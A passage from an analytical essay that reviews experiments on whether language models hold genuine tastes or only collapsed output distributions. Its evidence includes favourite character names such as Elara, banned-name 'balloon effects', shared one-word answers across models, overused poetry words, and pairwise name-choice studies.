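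On the election questions, the effect of seeing earlier answers depended on the instructions. In fresh conversations, GPT-4o favoured Biden both when asked for its vote and when asked to pick one of the two men at random. In a single conversation, it kept voting for Biden but split its random picks about evenly. A high B-score on a random question therefore shows that the model can follow the instruction once it sees its earlier answers. Asking a model which digit it prefers is a more useful way to find out whether it likes 7.

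### When the favourite persists

Vo and colleagues interpret the zero for Biden as a sign of a genuine opinion. They recognise that a score near zero can also mean that the model chose an answer at a reasonable rate all along, but that can't be the case for an answer it gave every time. A more serious possibility is that the model keeps choosing Biden only because it has already chosen him several times, as in the repetitive endings of the self-conversations.

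Pure repetition would in fact give an average B-score of zero for any lean. Suppose that a model picks Biden 70% of the time in fresh conversations, and in a longer conversation always repeats its first answer. Seven in ten long conversations would then consist entirely of votes for Biden and the other three entirely of votes for Trump. Averaged over many conversations, Biden's share is 70% in both settings:

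0.7 − (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 0

The score would be zero even though the model had no opinion beyond its first draw. Vo and colleagues ran each test ten times, so checking each conversation separately would reveal this pattern when the first answers differ. That check can't show whether GPT-4o's vote fits the pattern, because the first answer was always Biden.

A drop in how often a model gives its top answer to a preference question is also hard to interpret. A user who asks 30 times which digit the model prefers seems to want a different answer, and the model may eventually give one to be polite. GPT-4o's top answers to the hard questions dropped by even more than its stated preferences, which suggests that repeating a question makes the model more likely to change any answer it isn't sure of. A preference that drops from 89% to 68% may therefore be weak, or it may be strong and have dropped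 because of social pressure.

Researchers could test whether a model has an opinion or only keeps its answers consistent by inserting five votes for Trump into the conversation, as though the model had cast them, and then asking again. A model with an opinion should go back to Biden, perhaps remarking on the change, while one that only keeps its answers consistent should go on voting for Trump. The same test would work for numbers if the conversation started with five statements that the model's preferred digit is 4.

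## Favourite names and words when they are banned, and across models

GPT-4o usually answers 42 when it picks a number from 1 to 100, and usually 37 when the request rules out 42. Researchers can forbid a favourite name in the same way, and the taste and artefact views predict different replacements. Someone who loves blackcurrant jam will probably buy another dark, sharp jam if the shop has run out. If a model has a taste for names like Elara, it should move to names with the same qualities, such as Elowen or Amara. If Elara is only the most probable name in a collapsed distribution, the next most probable name should replace it, whether or not the two are alike.

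The collapse view also predicts how common the replacements should be. Suppose that the forbidden names together belong to a share B of all characters. If the ban deletes those names and changes nothing else, every remaining name gets

new share = old share / (1 − B)

If B were 80%, a name that had 2% of the characters would rise to 10%, and the remaining names would keep their order.

### A ban on twenty names

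In November 2026, Mozo Quesada and colleagues reported an experiment that included such a ban. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each featuring five given things in a fixed order. The 20 are variants of ten models, because the researchers counted a model separately when it reasoned before writing, saw the five things as pictures, or had extra training against overused phrases.

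They measured repetition with the Slop Ratio ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output), which is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If c characters have a particular name and there are N characters in all, then

Slop Ratio = (sum of c × (c − 1) over all names) / (N × (N − 1))

In a group of ten characters, four are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four each have a unique name. Elara contributes 4 × 3 = 12, Elias contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the unique names contribute nothing. The ratio is 14/90, or about 0.16, so roughly one pair in six shares a name.

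The ratio doesn't depend on a list of known favourites, so it also detects new ones. The researchers split it into a part from names already given to at least 2% of the characters in a model's ordinary stories and a part from all other names.

They compared eight strategies. The table shows six, averaged over 19 models, and leaves out Llama 3.3, which rarely names its characters. The first column is the Slop Ratio as a percentage.

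| Strategy | Chance that two characters share a name | Share of the most common name | Different names per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 7.3% | 21% | 75 |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | about 8% | 23% | 78 |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 1.6% | 8% | 154 |
| Story first, names filled in afterwards | about 3% | 10% | 209 |
| Reviewer that sends back repeated names | 1.0% | 5% | 129 |
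| The researchers' own method, strictest version | 0.4% | 3% | 206 |

The ban nearly eliminated the old favourites, whose part of the ratio fell from 7.0% to 0.2%. New favourites then appeared, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. They write that the new names "concentrate just as heavily", but in their own averages the new names' part of the ratio rose only from 0.2% to 1.4%. That increase is less than a fifth of the old names' decline.

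In some models the effect was much stronger. Ministral 3 14B called 30 characters Elias in its ordinary stories and 42 characters Veyra after the ban. Llama 3.3 reversed the expected result. Without instructions, it gave a character a proper name in only 12% of its stories. With a list of forbidden names, it began naming characters freely, apparently because the list implied that names mattered. It called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its Slop Ratio rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

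Asking models in general terms to avoid clichés didn't help. The ratio rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change was small enough to be chance. Reasoning before writing didn't help either. Four models had versions with and without reasoning, and the ratio was 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher in the reasoning versions. Reasoning should have made favourite names rarer if they were only initial choices that reasoning would correct.

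The researchers' own method reduced the ratio by 95%. The model writes the story with blanks for the names, then uses verbalized sampling to propose five sets of names. A program counts the names used so far, discards any set containing a name that has become too common, and uses the most probable remaining set. Most of the improvement comes from the blanks and the five proposals, which cut the ratio by 89% even when the program rejected nothing. But they did not always change which name a model used most. In one run without rejections, Elara remained the most common name that Qwen 3.5 9B gave its characters through all 209 stories, with a share of 9% to 12%.

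### What replaced the old favourites

The next table compares five models' three most common names under three conditions, with the number of characters in about 200 stories.

| Model | No special instruction | Ban on 20 names | Program rejects overused names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber 68, Elara 42, Elias 20 | Hemlock 44, Fitzwilliam 36, Zephyr 24 | Alistair Finch 7, Renzo Bellini 5, Elowen 4 |
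| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara 74, Leo 24, Barnaby 19 | Zog 30, Zephyr 24, Vex 17 | Elian Voss 11, Elian Vane 7, Kaelen 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, reasoning | Elara 60, Elias 17, Leo 16 | Vael 16, Vaelen 13, Vaelis 10 | Elowen 5, Maelis 4, Unicorn 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias 75, Elara 26, Elian 18 | Zorion 19, Thalric 19, Zéphirin 12 | Kaelen Voss 8, Kaelen Thorne 8, Kaelen Vane 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira 19, Mara 9, Lina 8 | Rowan 6, Mara 4, Maribel 3 | Elena 3, Elara 3, Élian 2 |

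A few replacements under the ban resemble the originals. Vael and Vaelen have the soft vowels and the "l" of Elara, and Maribel is close to Mara. But we wouldn't expect someone who liked Elara to choose Zog instead, and Hemlock and Fitzwilliam have little in common with Tiber, Elara or each other.

This favours the collapse view, and so does the researchers' list of names that language models are known to overuse, which already included Hemlock and Fitzwilliam. These two may well have been the next most likely names after the banned ones. The data set includes every character, so anyone could check how Hemlock ranked in Gemma's ordinary stories.

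However, the formula for simple deletion doesn't fit Gemma well. In its ordinary stories, the five most common names were given to 56% of the characters, and 89 other names shared the rest. Those figures and the published counts imply that a name outside the top 20 appeared at most three times. If the ban had only deleted 20 names, such a name would have risen to at most about 4% of the characters, but Hemlock reached roughly 10%. Chance may explain part of the gap because the counts are small, but the ban also seems to have changed the relative probabilities of the remaining names.

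The ban probably worked as a request for unusual names. After it, the share of characters' names found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in the English stories and from 43% to 9% in the German ones. Different models also moved to the same unusual name. Zephyr, or a close variant such as Zephyrine, was among the three most common names after the ban for six of the ten underlying models, which come from five companies.

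When the program rejected the forbidden names itself, without giving the model a list of them, the replacements were much more like the originals. Elian, Elowen and Kaelen, for example, sound similar to Elara and Elias. The share of real English names was 44%, close to the usual level.

A taste for soft, slightly archaic names would produce this result, but so would collapse. Similar names appear in similar stories, so a model that gives Elara a high probability is likely to give Elowen a fairly high one too, whether or not it favours anything about them. The two explanations predict different results only for names that are similar but improbable, or probable but dissimilar, and neither experiment looked for one. Banning 20 names that a model hardly ever uses would at least be a useful control. If Gemma still used Hemlock, that would show that the presence of a ban list was causing the choice,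 whichever names were on it.

The models also didn't always obey the ban. Barnaby was the third most common name in Qwen 3.5 9B's ordinary stories, used for 10 characters, so it should have been on that model's list of banned names. After the ban it was the most common, used for 25. Mentioning a name to forbid it may have made the model more likely to use it.

A replacement name can also resemble the original in theme rather than sound. For TechRadar's *Why do so many AI chatbots call themselves Nova?*, a reporter asked several chatbots to name themselves. Grok's first answer was to keep its own name. When the reporter pressed for another, it gave Hitch, short for Hitchhiker, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The taste view predicts this kind of replacement, which keeps a theme but drops the word. But xAI cited the book as an inspiration for Grok when it launched the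 chatbot, so the theme has an obvious source, and this was a single conversation.

Another result from the ban experiment counts against a general liking for Elara. Qwen 3.5 9B called 48 characters Elara when it received the five things to include as a list of words, but only four when it received them as pictures. Its Slop Ratio fell from 13.5% to 1.4%. Pictures reduced repetition in four of the five models tested both ways. The exception was Gemma, which used Tiber about as often with pictures as with words. But Tiber was a favourite only in English, and was never in Gemma's top two in Spanish, French or German.

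### Second choices are shared too

If every model moves to Zephyr, that is weak evidence of any one model's taste. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found the same agreement on a much larger scale. It asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, eight times per category, with requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees and hammer 95% for tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

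Models that avoided the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. Zephyr may similarly be a common answer when models are asked for an unusual name.

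Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *CreativityNeuro* when they asked six small open models for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output.

People agree with each other much less than models do. For 14 categories with full records of people's first answers, Parikh gave each model one vote. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% of the people's. The records come from American students of about 2004, so a wider group would probably vary even more. In a larger set of 20 categories, country was an exception. Two thirds of the students named their home country, the United States, but the models, which have no home country, named it only twice in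 820 answers.

Shared training data is the simplest explanation for so much agreement. The companies train on overlapping web text, and some also train on other models' output. Nearly all of the 105 models favour oaks, which would be very unlikely if each had acquired its tastes independently. This agreement is evidence about where a default came from, but it doesn't help decide whether the default is a taste. Most people like sugar for the same reasons, and their liking for it is still a taste.

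The shared answers also aren't simply the most common words. Parikh compared the answers with word frequencies in ordinary text, and the models' favourite was the most frequent option in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet only four of 828 vegetable answers were "potato". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. The choice more likely depends on how strongly a word is associated with a particular kind of request.

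The effects of small changes to the request support this. With a one-word limit, the models' favourite painter was Picasso, at 59%. Without the limit, it was Vincent van Gogh. Someone who liked Picasso best wouldn't switch to van Gogh just because two words were allowed. Similarly, diamond made up 30% of the answers when the request was for a gemstone, but 88% when 44 of the models were asked for a precious stone.

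Parikh also traced part of the pattern through training. Base versions of open models already ranked the shared answer first among a handful of popular ones in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers more than any other stage. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version picked it 14% of the time. Later stages reduced this to 7% and then 2%.

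"Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, an assistant calls an invented tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". The examples are a plausible source, but Parikh did not retrain the model without them.

Some shared favourites may also come from human feedback, reflecting the tastes of the people who rated the answers. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on human feedback use certain words much more than models without it, and that human evaluators in the study preferred texts containing many of those words. "Serendipity" in OLMo doesn't fit this explanation, because it became rarer after the model had learned from preferences.

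### Light, plea and unwavsystem

Models share some favourites in their poems and have others of their own. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models for *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 subjects, and had 19 models each write a request for every combination. The varied wording makes it unlikely that one phrase in a prompt caused the results.

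Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Light is a common subject in human poetry too, so a figure for comparable human poems is needed to show how much more often the models use the word.

"Plea" is much less expected. It appeared in 53% of the poems by the smallest Gemma 3 model and 26% of those by the largest, but in no more than 2% of any other model's. Other models also had favourite words, though these were less exclusive to them. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used "quiet" in two thirds of its poems. Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Gemma repeatedly opened with dust motes, and it was the only family whose most common openings didn't also appear in another family's poems.

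The models had alternatives to the rhymes they used most. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words on nearby lines, and the most varied rhymed 6,929. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The most common 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of word use, compared with 25% for the human poets.

The comparison with people exaggerates the gap because the human collection has 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains many more words that appear only once or twice, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text. Even so, the long lists of rhymes show that the models know many words suitable for a poem, so a small vocabulary doesn't explain the repetition. Matthews and Hamilton call leaving those words unused laziness, but it is also compatible with a taste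 for the favourite words.

A word that only one model family overuses can look like a personal favourite, because it is harder to explain by data that all companies share. It may still be an artefact of the developer's private data or training methods. OLMo, for example, is the only family in the study to have written "unwavsystem", apparently in place of "unwav'ring", with the token for "system" where the apostrophe should have been. It also wrote "donsystem" for "don't". These errors are as distinctive as anything in the collection.

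Other words used by only one model family have similarly mundane explanations. Many of the words only Ministral used are French, as expected of models from a French company. Gemma is the only family that used "initially" or "relatively" in a poem.

Gemma may have learned "plea" as a convenient way to end a line, since it rhymes with "sea", "free", "tree" and "me". If so, the word should be much rarer in haiku and free verse than in sonnets. If it is just as common in unrhymed poems, and Gemma also writes about pleading without using the word, a liking for the theme becomes more plausible.

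Similarities between related models also suggest that individual habits come from training. When Parikh set aside the popular answers, related models still shared particular rare ones. The model with the most similar rare answers was a relative in 56 of 93 cases, compared with about 43 expected from how often each model gave rare answers. Relatives usually share data and methods, so they would share these habits whether they were artefacts or tastes.

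An answer that one model gives consistently can also be common among other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight attempts. Most models named apple as their fruit, but when they didn't, most said mango, and one version of GPT-5.6 also chose mango every time. A few months later, Claude Fable 5.1 gave answers that were closer to the consensus overall.

Brzozowski and Chung found favourite pairs of characters' names as well as favourite single names. Claude's Elena Vasquez often appeared with Marcus Chen, and Gemini's Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova, but GPT's Elara Voss had no regular pairing. Claude's pair appeared together about twice as often as the names' separate frequencies would predict, so the model repeats the pair as well as each name. Claude's earlier change from Elena Rodriguez to Elena Vasquez also kept more of the original name than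 most of the changes that followed the ban.

Models from different companies use the surname Voss. In the test reported in Voss, Claude named 31 of 100 spaceship pilots Kira Voss. Elara Voss recurs in GPT's output, and in the ban experiment Gemini produced Kaelen Voss and Qwen produced Elian Voss. A full name can therefore seem particular to one model even when almost all models use part of it.

### Letting models choose between names

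In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two names, whereas a model that simply writes a name hasn't rejected an alternative. They formed 200 pairs from the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census. They showed each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, which made 20,000 choices per model. They did the same with numbers and invented cities.

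The table shows how often a name with a given feature beat a name that had less of it. A figure of 50% means the feature made no difference.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| More popular for babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| More popular for babies in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
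| More soft, rounded sounds | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

The title refers to an old finding in psychology that people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. Models tended to choose bouba-like names, but they more clearly favoured recently fashionable names and names that begin with a vowel. They also favoured invented city names that begin with a vowel.

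Features overlap. Many currently fashionable names, for example, begin with a vowel. Blumer and colleagues therefore built further pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible. Recent popularity still increased a name's chance of winning by 25% to 36%. The controls changed the result for multiples of ten, which lost more often than they won for four of the five models in the original comparisons but had a clear advantage in the controlled pairs.

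This preference holds across many wordings and responds when researchers change the favoured quality, so it meets two of the criteria for a taste better than anything from the story-writing experiments. But the models gave up nothing by choosing as they did. All five also leaned the same way, so the preference probably has a shared source. An obvious candidate is the names parents have chosen over the past few decades, as recorded in the training text.

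The wording still mattered. When asked "Which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the name that came first in the alphabet almost every time. Blumer and colleagues measured how consistent the choices were by counting how many had to be ignored for the rest to fit a single ranking. In an earlier data set, this was 7% of the choices between names when a vote across all 50 wordings decided each choice, and mostly 10% to 28% for individual wordings. For numbers, "put first" was again the most consistent wording, with only 0.2% of choices ignored, because the model was sorting the numbers. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't by itself show a preference.

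Position is a more serious problem for Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring a particular name, but also hides it. If a model always picked the first name, every name would win exactly half the time, just as if the model were indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) ran into this problem in a small test of taste that included a café name, a colour pairing and a melody. Claude Opus's choices were almost evenly split, which could mean either indifference or a fixed preference for one position.

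A model's choices can also differ from what it tends to write. All five models chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, yet models asked for a random number up to 100 tend to give 42 or 47, not 99. There was a similar mismatch with the 200 city names, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written itself in runs with a common theme. In the later choices, it favoured cities from mythology, the ancient world and the video game *The Sims 4*, all from the last third of its list. It tended not to choose earlier names based on medieval trades, such as Wainwright's Wheel and Chandler's Wick. Length may explain some of this, because the models generally preferred shorter city names.

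The people's names that models write and those they choose seem to match better. Elara, Elias and Elena all begin with a vowel and sound soft, although Marcus, Mara and Leo are common too. This gives an independent way to judge the replacements in the ban experiment. If models favour names that begin with a vowel, their new favourites should begin with one more often than chance would suggest. Among the 19 models other than Llama 3.3, the name at the top of the list began with a vowel for six in ordinary stories, two after the ban, and 11 when the program rejected overused names.

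The 11 fit a mild taste that persists when the favourite is unavailable, while the two suggest that a list of forbidden names can override it. Each of the top names in the last condition belongs to only a handful of characters, so a few different stories could change the count. Blumer and colleagues never offered Elara as a choice, because it is far too rare to be in the census top 100. Adding Elara, Hemlock and Zephyr to the list would show whether the models prefer the names they write.
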